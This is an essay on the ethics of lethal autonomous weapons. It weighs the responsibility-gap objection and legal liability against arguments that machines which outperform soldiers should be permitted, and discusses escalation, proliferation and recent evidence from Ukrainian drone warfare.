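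The broader outcome includes every way the mission could go, so the commander controls it just by controlling whether to launch. That seems enough to make her answerable, but Himmelreich leaves open when she would also be to blame. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) goes further and holds that we can morally blame a commander whose weapon kills the wrong person, because she had a choice whether to activate it. But the rescue leader also had a choice, and having a choice does not show that someone chose badly.

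Several other writers deny the gap because they think the machine matters little. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that in almost every case some person is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that the weapons are not morally problematic in principle, and he sums up his view on the Practical Ethics blog as "no killer robots, just us". On this view, nothing falls into Sparrow's middle ground between tools and people.

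### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller accept one kind of responsibility gap, which they think ordinary engineering already creates. An engineer designs a road bridge to carry certain loads in certain weather for a certain number of years. Simpson and Müller call the reliability the bridge ought to have its tolerance level. If a 7-ton truck brings down a bridge with a 5-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the bridge falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector as well. But if it falls after rain that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

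Some failures can be seen only across many cases. Suppose a malaria drug is acceptable only if it causes hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. A single patient who hallucinates does not show that the drug fails this standard. The company may owe him compensation, since it knew the drug could cause serious harm, but it may still have been right to sell the drug.

Simpson and Müller propose that regulators set an acceptable rate of wrongful strikes for autonomous weapons, engineers build each munition to meet it, and commanders use it only in approved conditions. If a munition hits a bus because one of them failed in this duty, that person is to blame. Even if they all do their jobs, a munition will occasionally hit a bus, and nobody will be to blame.

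They then ask whether any such rate could be acceptable. The passengers never agreed to the risk, and the weapon seems to protect the other side's soldiers at their expense. To decide when a risk is fair, Simpson and Müller imagine 20 million people who each start with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. They take the first two of these policies from the philosopher James Lenman:

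| Policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Cut everyone's risk to 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Cut the risk of 19 million people to 1 in 19 million, but raise that of the other million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half, and cut it to 1 in 1 million for the rest | 10 |
| Cut everyone's risk to 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Raising the risk for a million people seems wrong even though it saves nine more lives than the even cut to 1 in 1 million, because it endangers some people for the sake of others. Removing the risk for half the population is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think a good enough autonomous weapon resembles this second case, because it takes one side's soldiers out of danger and lowers the risk to the other side's civilians. An even cut to 1 in 2 million would be fairer, but no weapon offers an equivalent.

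They therefore set two conditions, under the slogan "Regulate; don't ban." The weapon must endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and as little as is technologically feasible. They expect some weapons to meet both conditions, such as one that patrols a border for armoured vehicles with distinctive heat signatures.

The munition might be safer than a gunner for nearly everyone on the road but more dangerous for people who ride in buses with luggage racks, and an overall casualty rate would hide this. Simpson and Müller say that people who impose a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it, so by their own principle that rate isn't enough. Testers would have to look for groups that the weapon endangers more than a gunner would.

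According to this reply, the gap remains but we can live with it. Champagne (2025) attributes a similar compromise to the philosopher Peter Königs, who holds that the gap exists but is not a problem.

### What the law already provides

Current law already assigns some of the responsibility that seems to be missing. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) discusses autonomous cyber weapons, but its main legal point also applies to munitions. International law attributes the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, to the state, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a program carried out the attack. If the strike on the bus was unlawful, the commander's state is responsible. But if everyone took all feasible precautions, the strike may have been a lawful accident, and the state might owe nothing.

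A state could close that hole with a new law making it liable for every civilian whom its autonomous weapons kill by mistake, without proof of fault. Simpson and Müller point out that someone can be strictly liable in law without being morally to blame, and suggest strict liability might reduce unjust deaths by giving the liable party a reason to prevent them. *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) describes how victims lose their right to a remedy when nobody can tell who the perpetrator was. Strict liability would help with this too, because the passengers' families could bring a claim against the state without naming an officer.

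Criminal law is harder to adapt. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) explains that a commander or programmer can help cause an attack without being legally responsible for it, because responsibility also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Prosecutors might turn to Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty governing the International Criminal Court. It covers military commanders who knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing crimes. But a munition cannot form criminal intent, so prosecutors would have to say whose crime the commander failed to prevent.

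Malik and colleagues find another obstacle in the *Blaškić* case, in which the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted a similar rule. The chamber required information that had actually put the commander on notice, and held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The Rome Statute's wording is broader, so the argument remains open there. Even so, Himmelreich's commander, who knows only that mistakes will happen, could be answerable yet very unlikely to be convicted.

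Heller objects to this argument by comparing the machine's mistakes with human ones. A gunner who honestly mistakes a bus for a carrier does not intend to kill civilians and probably commits no war crime either. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, stresses how hard it is to attribute criminal responsibility to people who have little or no control over the targeting. Heller's comparison still weakens the criminal version of the gap considerably. But investigators can question a gunner about his judgement and may find that he was careless or lying. They cannot examine the judgement this way when a munition picks the target, because no person made it.

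Records could partly replace that interview. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that AI systems can improve on them by logging the information they used and the options they rejected. On this view, an audit trail supplies evidence for holding the commander to account rather than absolving her. That seems right, but a log showing that the software identified a carrier with 93% confidence would not establish whether anyone should have trusted it.

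Commanders also have existing duties under the First Additional Protocol. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites these duties and notes that the CCW states have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines. The affirmation does not specify which human is accountable. The same work warns that this is harder to determine because a weapon may act out of radio contact, faster than a commander can intervene, and alongside allies' systems.

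### Sharing the responsibility out

Some writers look for a group to hold responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command already solves the problem by distributing responsibility among many people. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) develops a political conception of collective responsibility. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) also finds collective responsibility helpful but would still prohibit weapons with no human on the loop, so solving the responsibility gap need not mean permitting such weapons.

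Small faults by a minister, a procurement officer, a programmer and a commander may add up to the whole failure, but if each of them acted reasonably, there is no fault to share.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose a more direct remedy, described in *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski 2023), under which an army could use an autonomous weapon only if some person accepted responsibility in advance. According to Adam Mickiewicz University, Chomanski complains that philosophers who write about the gap pay too little attention to how real armies assign responsibility and to the incentives their commanders face. An army could presumably find a volunteer who expected never to face a trial. A deeper problem is that accepting responsibility in advance does not make the volunteer guilty of wrongdoing, just as someone who agrees to pay a friend's fine owes the money but has not committed the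 offence.

| Reply | Was there a gap? | Does it need new law? |
|---|---|---|
| The commander chose to take the risk (Himmelreich) | No, if responsible means answerable | No, though someone must have the power to question her |
| Some failures are tolerable (Simpson and Müller) | Yes, in blame, but an acceptable one | Yes: error limits, testing and licensing |
| The state answers for its forces (Malik and colleagues) | Not between states, if the strike was unlawful | Only to cover lawful accidents |
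| The chain of command shares responsibility (Schulzke) | No | Perhaps clearer military rules on who does what |
| Someone accepts responsibility in advance (Taddeo and Blanchard) | Yes, until someone accepts | Yes: a rule against use without an acceptance |

Requiring a human to approve every strike would not avoid the responsibility gap. Sparrow noted in 2007 that a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe acts on a decision made by someone or something else. The Forge's *Moral Machines Battlefield* raises the same problem with an operator who, short of time, trusts a system that reports high confidence and approves a strike on a misidentified building. The fault might lie with the operator, the developers or the commander.

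### What regulation leaves out

Institutions could provide much of what people find missing when they complain of a responsibility gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) separates several problems that share the name. People may be unable to explain a decision to others, citizens may get no explanation from public bodies, and there may be no human aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Logs, public inquiries and clear command duties address all of these. To that extent, the objection depends on regulation and belongs with the technical grounds for restriction, alongside Amodei's complaint about missing guardrails.

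Blame is different because it depends on what someone did, knew or intended. Rules can still affect it in advance by changing what counts as careless. Once an army requires commanders to check the bus timetable, a commander who skips the check is to blame for a death that would otherwise have been nobody's fault. But no rule can make someone blameworthy for a death that occurs even though everyone followed the rules.

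A person can be to blame for a death without having intended or foreseen that particular death. A drunk driver does not foresee hitting a particular pedestrian, and we blame him anyway for taking an unreasonable risk. If blame did require intent or foresight of the particular death, nobody would be to blame for the passengers' deaths, however good the rules were, and the objection would be non-contingent. But if taking an unreasonable risk is enough, the only deaths that regulation leaves with nobody to blame are those that result from reasonable risks, and armies that use artillery already cause many of those.

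Such deaths can still be hard to bear. Himmelreich cites Danaher's term "retribution gap" for cases in which people want to punish someone but cannot find a culprit. An army under public pressure might then punish an officer who is easy to blame, which is the injustice Sparrow feared. Good procedures could protect the officer, but they would not satisfy families who want someone punished.

The moral version of the objection is most plausible in Sparrow's original case, in which a machine knowingly kills soldiers who are surrendering. It seems wrong to call their deaths an accident, because the machine chose to kill them, yet it cannot bear blame for that choice. Compensation and a full log would not change that. Himmelreich would reply that the commander also accepted the risk that the machine would have bad intentions. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, proposes ways to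 hold machines themselves responsible, though he concedes that these differ from the way we hold people responsible. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, attribute the problem to how we think about responsibility rather than to any technology. If they are right, neither engineers nor lawmakers can settle it, but this does not make it a strong reason for a ban.

The ICRC is right about a small part of the gap, and Lim is right about most of it. The part that remains after regulation depends on two premises that many people reject: that a choice can be the machine's instead of its commander's, and that there must be someone to blame for every wrongful death in war.

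### Why accuracy doesn't close the gap

A more accurate munition causes fewer wrongful deaths, so there are fewer for which someone might have to answer. But greater accuracy does not make anyone responsible for the wrongful deaths that still occur, and it can remove the grounds for blaming a commander. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions over roads used by buses. If 5% hit the wrong vehicle, there will be about 50 wrongful strikes, and a commander who knew the rate and launched anyway was reckless and is to blame for each of them. If the rate falls to 0.1%, there will be about one wrongful strike, but the commander may have had good reason to launch. In that case, no one is to blame for the strike, and there is a responsibility gap that did not exist at the higher error rate.

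As the weapons improve, mistaken strikes for which nobody is to blame become rarer, unless the army responds by launching many more munitions. The responsibility objection still passes the equal-performance test, because each remaining mistake could be nobody's fault. However, the same is true of a competent gunner's honest mistakes. Civilians at risk would also presumably prefer one wrongful strike with nobody to blame to 50 that were each an officer's fault.

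## The case for permitting machines that outperform soldiers

Some engineers, philosophers and governments argue that armies should be allowed to use autonomous weapons once the weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and some of them think armies then ought to use them. They reason that if civilians would rather face one wrongful strike than 50, those civilians have a complaint against an army that owns the more accurate weapon but doesn't use it.

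The duty to take precautions gives the argument a legal basis. The First Additional Protocol requires attackers to choose, as far as is feasible, the weapons and methods that will do the least harm to civilians. If the commander at the bridge could stop the carriers with either a gunner who hits the wrong vehicle in 4% of attacks or a munition that does so in 2%, she might have a duty to launch the munition.

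People who would permit machines that outperform soldiers agree with those who want restrictions on technical grounds that soldiers should not kill civilians by mistake. This premise is a reason to restrict an autonomous weapon only while it makes more of these mistakes than a soldier would, and it becomes a reason to permit the weapon once it makes fewer. *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), by the Washington think tank CNAS, argued to diplomats in Geneva that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of the current state of technology, which may improve.

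An objection to a machine's performance does not automatically become a recommendation once the machine improves. A munition that performs only as well as a human gunner overcomes the objection but gives the commander no reason to prefer it. A low error rate also answers only part of the technical case for restriction, which includes testing, law and oversight.

### Fear, anger and self-preservation

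The best-known version of the argument comes from Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he accepts that no machine will behave perfectly in war, but he is convinced that machines "can perform more ethically than human soldiers". He relies more on how badly people behave in battle than on how good machines are.

The first advantage on his list is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint at a bridge too fast at dusk. The driver may be a suicide bomber, or a father with a sick child and bad brakes. A soldier who waits to find out may die, so he shoots early. A robot could let the car come right up to it, because the army would lose only a machine. The advantage is real, but somebody has to program the robot to wait and accept the risk of doing so. An officer who needs to hold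 the bridge may not want a robot that lets cars get that close.

Soldiers also get angry, frightened and exhausted. Arkin cites a Second World War study that found that 98% of surviving troops had suffered some kind of psychiatric trauma after 60 days of continuous combat. He lists revenge for lost friends, frustration, youth and unclear orders among the explanations for war crimes. Engineers need not build the first three into a weapon, but people could still give it unclear orders.

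Arkin also cites what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe and ignore the rest. He says this is believed to have contributed to the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thinks robots need not share this fault. But a model trained on lopsided examples, like the one that learned to treat darkness as permission to strike, could make a similar mistake.

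Finally, Arkin expects machines to have better sensors than people, to combine information from many sources faster, and to report abuses by the soldiers they work beside. He acknowledges that much of this is a forecast. When he wrote, nobody had put the laws of war into a form a machine could reason with in real time, or built software that could reliably tell combatants from civilians, and he said it was too early to know whether the project would succeed.

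### What the Iraq survey measured

Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a US Army survey in Iraq. As Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, reports, a small team of army experts questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between August and October 2006. The team mainly studied mental health, but for the first time it also asked about ethics. Arkin takes these figures from its report:

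| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needless damage to property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17% thought soldiers should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated someone as those with low levels.

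These are disturbing answers, but they bear only indirectly on autonomous weapons. Mistreatment in the survey meant hitting or kicking a noncombatant or destroying property without need. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) also lists stealing. The figure does not measure how often troops shot the wrong person. Soldiers mostly have the chance to kick people or break their belongings on patrols and house searches. The munition over the village road would replace a gunner or a pilot, who seldom meets a civilian, so an army would have to send robots into people's homes to prevent what the survey measured.

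At a press briefing, the army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said that troops who had bad thoughts did not act on them, and she credited their leaders. Her claim fits poorly with the 10% who admitted mistreating people, and the true share may be higher because soldiers have reasons to hide mistreatment.

Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even after training. Yet the survey team recommended ethics training because it thought troops could do better. According to the ICRC's *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (2024), researchers have done little systematic quantitative work on whether such training changes what soldiers do. In one American brigade in Iraq, soldiers questioned three months after a short course reported needless damage to property less than half as often as soldiers questioned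 before it, though the course may have changed only what they reported. Still, the human record against which Arkin wants to measure machines can improve too.

### Riesen's argument from risk to soldiers

Erich Riesen's argument on the Blog of the APA requires machines only to match people, not to outperform them as Arkin's does. Riesen starts from Bradley Strawser's 2010 defense of remotely piloted drones. Strawser, one of the three philosophers behind the argument from right reasons, argued that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk, so it has a duty to send a drone if the drone can do a pilot's job without a significant loss of capability.

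Strawser did not extend this duty to autonomous weapons, because he thought the objections to them outweighed it. Riesen replies that soldiers face dangers besides death. Drone pilots in Nevada are safe from enemy fire, but they may still suffer from depression, guilt and post-traumatic stress. They also face what he calls moral risk, the risk of becoming culpable for a wrongful killing. He concludes that states should spare their soldiers all these risks where they can. In his view, states should therefore use an autonomous weapon once it follows the laws of war as well as the average system with a human in the loop, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

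To show that moral risk matters, Riesen imagines a drone strike that would kill three terrorists and three civilians. The decision falls either to one commander or to a secret vote by a panel of eleven (four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders). Even if both would make the same wrong decision, he says, the panel would be better because its members share the guilt. In his view, the badness of guilt, like that of pain, rises more than in proportion to its amount. If doubling a person's guilt made it four times as bad, eleven people sharing the guilt equally would together bear one eleventh of the badness that the lone commander bears.

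The arithmetic works only if each person's guilt shrinks when more people share responsibility. If eleven people knowingly vote to kill three civilians wrongly, each may be as guilty as the lone commander would have been. Even if sharing does reduce guilt, people who expect to feel less of it may take less care. Riesen correctly answers that diffuse responsibility cannot make a machine careless, but it could make the people who test the machine and decide when to launch it careless. His argument about psychological harm is stronger, because the harm to drone crews does not depend on any theory of guilt.

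Riesen also argues that robots could benefit the people under attack. In his view, armies should use nonlethal force when it doesn't put their own troops at unnecessary risk, but it usually does. Armies could send robots instead, since losing a robot costs only money. He cites John Canning, an engineer who hoped to build a machine that would destroy weapons and spare the people holding them. Such a machine would not need to determine whether a farmer with a rifle was a fighter. But Riesen concedes that a remotely controlled robot could do the same.

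He thinks states should keep developing the weapons and should not ban them now, but he leaves open whether the balance of reasons will ultimately favour using them.

### The humanitarian case from Washington

Governments have made a similar case without the philosophy. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the CCW experts, lists five ways in which autonomy could reduce harm to civilians:

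- Munitions could destroy or disarm themselves when they no longer serve their purpose.
- Software could search hours of video and alert commanders to civilians and protected buildings.
- Better models could predict the effects of a strike more accurately.
- Weapons that identify and track targets automatically could hit them with smaller warheads.
- Machines could reduce the need to fire back at once in self-defence.

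The paper supports the fourth point with the example of the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a handful of newly developed laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Bombs that missed the bridge could hit people, so better guidance plausibly spared many.

But a human chose that bridge, and most of the paper's examples help people to see, predict or aim while leaving the choice of target to them. Some of the listed software is decision support, and a missile that guides itself to its operator's intended target is precise without choosing whom to attack. The clearest exception is a bomb whose submunitions find and attack tanks and armoured vehicles by themselves, much like the munition over the village road. So the paper shows that computers can make war less deadly for civilians, but gives much less reason to think that taking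 the choice away from people would do so.

In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States argued against new bans, fearing that they would hold back "smart" weapons and leave armies with "dumb" ones that endanger civilians more. That could happen if a treaty defined its terms carelessly. A treaty that restricted only the selection of targets would not affect laser guidance, collateral damage software or self-destructing shells.

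### A war in which nobody dies

Defenders of dignity, right reasons or responsibility could accept everything so far about accuracy and still object. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, tries to show that their objections prove too much. He imagines two states that agree to settle a dispute by sending only autonomous weapons into a zone without civilians. Every soldier stays at home and both sides accept the result, as they would after a duel between champions. He also stipulates that the war breaks no rules of combat and brings no tyrant to power. His argument then runs as follows:

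1. A war without death is morally permissible.
2. So the imagined war is permissible.
3. The war consists of deploying autonomous weapons.
4. On the standard accounts, deploying such weapons is impermissible, because they cannot respect their enemies or act for the right reasons.
5. So the imagined war is both permissible and impermissible.

Madock avoids the contradiction by rejecting the standard accounts. He thinks they describe something regrettable about the weapons but leave out what matters most in war, which is death and suffering. He grants that there would still be a responsibility gap if something went wrong, but considers it minor compared with saving countless lives.

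The fourth step is doubtful. Sparrow's requirement of respect concerns what people do to other people, and the argument from right reasons concerns decisions to kill. Neither applies to the imagined war, because nobody in it attacks or kills a person. So a defender of either account can call the robot duel permissible and still object when the munition attacks three soldiers in a carrier.

A better test of the objections is a war in which machines kill ten soldiers and human armies would have killed 10,000. The objections would apply to the machines, and anyone who considers them absolute would have to say that only the war between human armies was permissible. This is a serious problem for Asaro, as Lim reads him, and for Rosert and Sauer, who reject delegation under any circumstances. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim only a pro tanto reason against using the machines, so they can say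 that saving 9,990 lives outweighs it.

Madock does not recommend deploying the weapons. He wants philosophers to look harder for what makes their use wrong, and allows that readers may take his argument to show that a human must always stand behind a lethal decision. He also agrees with Sparrow that an army would gain nothing by replacing soldiers with machines that could bear blame.

### Which human to compare

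The result of all these arguments depends on what the machine is compared with. Amoroso and Tamburrini's standard, as Lim quotes it, was a competent and conscientious soldier. Arkin's evidence concerns actual soldiers, including angry and exhausted ones. Riesen's comparison is with the average system that keeps a human in the loop, such as a drone and its crew.

Comparing a machine with the average soldier overstates the machine's benefit, because the army could also reduce soldiers' errors through rest, better sergeants and the removal of the worst offenders. The best soldier is too high a standard, because no army can put its best gunner on every road. If she errs in 1% of attacks and the munition in 2%, the commander should prefer her when she is available, but her lower error rate is no reason to keep the munition from a unit whose gunners err in 4%.

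Arkin most needs to compare the machine with a person who has the same equipment. Better sensors and faster processing help any officer who can see the output, and a remote operator is not in danger at the checkpoint either. The autonomous weapon still differs in that it has no emotions, can react faster than any operator, and can keep working when the enemy jams the radio link. Remote control does not remove every human failing, as Arkin notes that operators have misused armed drones and worries that distance makes killing feel unreal.

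Suppose that gunners alone hit the wrong vehicle in 4% of attacks, the munition alone in 2%, and an officer with the munition's camera feed, its software and a minute to think in 1%. The munition makes fewer errors than the gunners, but an army that chose it over the officer would hit the wrong vehicle ten more times in every 1,000 attacks. The officer could also do no better than the munition, or worse. An officer with five seconds adds nothing, and one who distrusts the software may overrule it when it is right. The United States concedes part of this in its 2024 submission, observing that an operator who only presses a button by reflex exercises little, if any, judgement.

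The duty to take precautions concerns what is feasible, which suggests how to choose a baseline. A commander should compare the munition with the best alternative she has on that road at that hour. When forty missiles arrive within a minute at sea, the alternative may be a crew that cannot keep up. Over the village, the radio link works and the carrier will take ten minutes to reach the bridge, so the alternative is an officer who can look at the screen.

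### More accurate attacks, and more of them

Even a munition that beats every human baseline might not save civilians overall. The number of wrongful strikes is the number of attacks multiplied by the error rate, and accuracy lowers only the rate. An invented example shows how the total could rise:

| | Attacks | Error rate | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunners | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Munitions, same number of attacks | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
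| Munitions, twice as many attacks | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Munitions, three times as many attacks | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |

Halving the error rate saves civilians only if the army less than doubles its attacks, and it might well more than double them. A munition needs no crew to train, feed or bring home, and a commander who would not risk a pilot to attack one carrier may be willing to use a munition on it. Soldiers may also hold their fire more often than their officers know. Arkin reports an American study of 400 men in the Second World War, in which 80% had the chance to fire at the enemy and only 15% did. Historians have since questioned the study, but if it was even roughly right, machines that always fired would shoot far more often than soldiers do.

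Accuracy can also reduce the number of attacks, as it did at Thanh Hoa. And 3,000 attacks in a month might end a war that would otherwise have lasted a year. So the error rate per attack cannot settle whether better weapons kill more or fewer civilians.

In the last row of the table, the weapons work properly, and each of the 3,000 attacks may be lawful, well aimed and acceptable in principle. The objection is to how commanders and governments use such weapons. It is contingent, since they could show restraint, but it still passes the equal-performance test. Improvement may even strengthen the objection, because a military would buy 3,000 munitions only if they were accurate. The same holds for the worries that Amanda Sharkey groups under global security.

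### Whether wars would become easier to start

There could be more wars, as well as more attacks in each. Noel Sharkey argued in 2008 that fewer body bags coming home mean "fewer disincentives to start wars". Asaro wrote in the same year that robot soldiers might "make it easier for leaders to take an unwilling nation into war". Heather Roff, whom *The Automation of Authority* quotes, holds that even a defensive war fails the proportionality test if the defender knowingly plans to use such weapons, because of their likely effects on how the war ends and whether it achieves its just aims.

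Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, doubt that the principles of just war can support this worry. *Jus ad bellum* is the part of just war theory that says when a state may go to war. Among other things, the good that a war will do must be in proportion to its destruction, and war must be the last resort. They raise four difficulties:

- Nobody can calculate whether cheaper wars would do more harm overall, because the sum would have to cover a whole series of future wars, each affecting the next.
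- Both sides of the debate confuse proportionality with precision. A small blast radius is a property of a weapon, whereas proportionality depends on the purpose of the war and everything that it costs.
- New weapons change what war is, so it makes little sense to count wars before and after them as if they were the same thing. To people who fear a rush to war, they reply "rush to what?"
- If leaders go to war before trying other means, the leaders have broken the rule of last resort, and the weapon has not.

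These points weaken the philosophical argument much more than the practical worry, which Blanchard and Taddeo accept may come true. Governments often have to act on risks that they cannot calculate. Deaths can still be counted even if people change what they call war. And although a leader who starts a needless war is to blame for it, citizens may still prefer not to make such wars easier to start. This preference fits Harry van der Linden's principle, discussed by Regan and Davidovic, that states should prepare for war in ways that minimise the risk of an unjust resort to force.

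Riesen replies that the same complaint applies to drones and anything else that makes fighting safer, and that how much making war safer also makes it more likely is an empirical question. He is right that critics need evidence and that they should worry about drones too. A commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* adds that states go to war over national interest, not because their weapons are precise, and expects any such effect to be small. That is only an opinion, but nobody in this exchange has measured the effect.

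Earlier technology such as the remotely piloted drone still needs a crew, so the number of trained people limits how many drones an army can fly. Autonomous weapons loosen that limit, which could matter because it lets a government fight a larger war without asking more of its citizens.

Blanchard and Taddeo cite Michael Walzer's argument that NATO's high-altitude bombing of Kosovo kept pilots safe by shifting the risks unacceptably onto civilians. Accurate autonomous weapons might have spared both pilots and civilians. They would also have made the decision to bomb easier. Whether that is bad depends partly on the war, since a government that would never send soldiers to stop a massacre or help an invaded neighbour might send machines.

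### Speed and spread

Autonomous weapons could also escalate a conflict that nobody chose. Suppose two armies face each other across a river, each with 100 autonomous guns, and each gun has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of firing at nothing. Together the guns would fire by mistake about seven times a year. Soldiers with orders to hold fire and telephone headquarters would not shoot back, but autonomous guns that return fire within a second would turn each mistake into an exchange of fire, which could grow before an officer could intervene.

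Better autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes, but an enemy's better weapons would also return fire faster, and armies that trust their weapons are more likely to leave them switched on. Autonomy can also slow a conflict down because, as the United States pointed out in 2018, a system that shoots down incoming shells gives commanders more time to decide how to respond. The danger therefore seems to depend on whether the system stops projectiles or attacks the people who launched them.

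Accuracy also makes a weapon more attractive to others. Unlike a conscientious gunner, who takes years to train, software can be copied, and a thief or a foreign buyer can keep the part that finds vehicles and delete the rule protecting the clinic. Arkin hopes that accurate recognition will protect civilians, but a munition that can reliably tell farmers from soldiers can also be used to hunt the farmers. An army that does not build such software leaves thieves no copy to take, though a rival can still write its own.

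### Soldiers who can refuse

At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Arkin sees the massacre as one reason to want machines, which do not kill out of rage. But another soldier, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson, helped to stop it. He landed between the troops and some of the villagers, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked.

Leaders who want to use human soldiers to commit a crime need many people to cooperate. Suppose each soldier has a 5% chance of refusing an order to massacre civilians, independently of the others. Among 100 soldiers, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.6%. If five technicians can carry out the same order with machines, and each is as likely to refuse as a soldier, the chance is about 77%. Real soldiers do not decide independently, and the Iraq survey suggests that many would stay silent about a comrade's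 crime. Even so, a few refusals can delay an atrocity or expose it.

Programmers could make a munition reject certain orders, and for ordinary crimes by junior officers that might work better than relying on a frightened private to refuse. It would not work when the government gives the order, because the government can have the software changed. Arkin's hope that machines will report abuses has the same limit, since the army that owns the machines also keeps their records.

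## Whether technical progress could remove the technical objection

The case for permitting machines that outperform soldiers assumes that such machines will exist and that armies will be able to recognize them. People who object on technical grounds can doubt either assumption. Some argue that current systems perform badly, which better sensors, training data and models could fix. Others argue that a system may perform well but nobody can show that it does. Answering them requires evidence from trials, not just a better model. A few believe that no machine could ever make lethal decisions well. If they have a proof, better engineering cannot answer it, and a defender of the weapons has to find a fault in the proof or explain why it does not apply to the weapon in question.

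### Hitting a target that a person chose

Much of the recent evidence about performance comes from Ukraine, where both armies use small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone near the target. Engineers responded with terminal guidance, software that takes over the final approach once the pilot has confirmed a target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the think tank CSIS, reports that terminal guidance raises the share of successful attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%.

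The figures are estimates rather than trial results, because the study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the drones. They are consistent with CSIS's report, in the same study, that armies once used eight or nine drones per target and now often use one or two. A drone that succeeds 10–20% of the time needs five to ten attempts per hit on average, and one that succeeds 70–80% of the time needs fewer than two. The improvement also matches a Ukrainian official's prediction, reported by The Christian Science Monitor in 2024, that AI would bring hit rates to around 80%. At the time, most units managed 30–50% and new pilots as little as 10%.

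So engineers have made fast progress on a problem they set out to solve. But the figures count hits on a target a person had already chosen, and a hit means landing within what CSIS calls a "reasonable radius". They do not measure whether anyone can tell a soldier from a farmer. If a pilot mistakes a bus for a carrier, terminal guidance makes the drone more likely to hit the bus.

Target-recognition software is a separate product, and accounts of its performance differ. CSIS describes one Ukrainian kit that can classify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, lock on from a kilometre away, and follow a vehicle moving at 64 km/h. A drone pilot whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed badly when a vehicle was on uneven ground. He may have been using an older system. Neither account includes an error rate.

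### Drones that choose for themselves

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target, and someone to retrain the model for new surroundings. The point about operators was out of date by May 2026, when analysts were describing the Hornet, a loitering munition that Ukraine launches towards an area more than 100 miles away, where it finds and tracks vehicles by itself. One analyst said its makers had trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). A defence source told Janes, a military intelligence publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026,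 *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The source did not say how many Hornets struck the wrong thing.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays a New York Times investigation, says operators sent the drone to the station and left it to pick its own target there. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that its makers had trained it to recognize propane tanks. In this case the failure is known, but nobody outside Russia knows how many similar drones flew without killing a civilian, so the attack gives no error rate either.

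On this account, the drone failed to get round a building on its way to the propane tanks; it did not misidentify anything. A better drone would have reached the tanks and blown up fuel at a petrol station in a city, which might well have killed more people. If attacking the station was unlawful, the fault lay with whoever chose the tanks as the target, and better recognition would not have corrected it.

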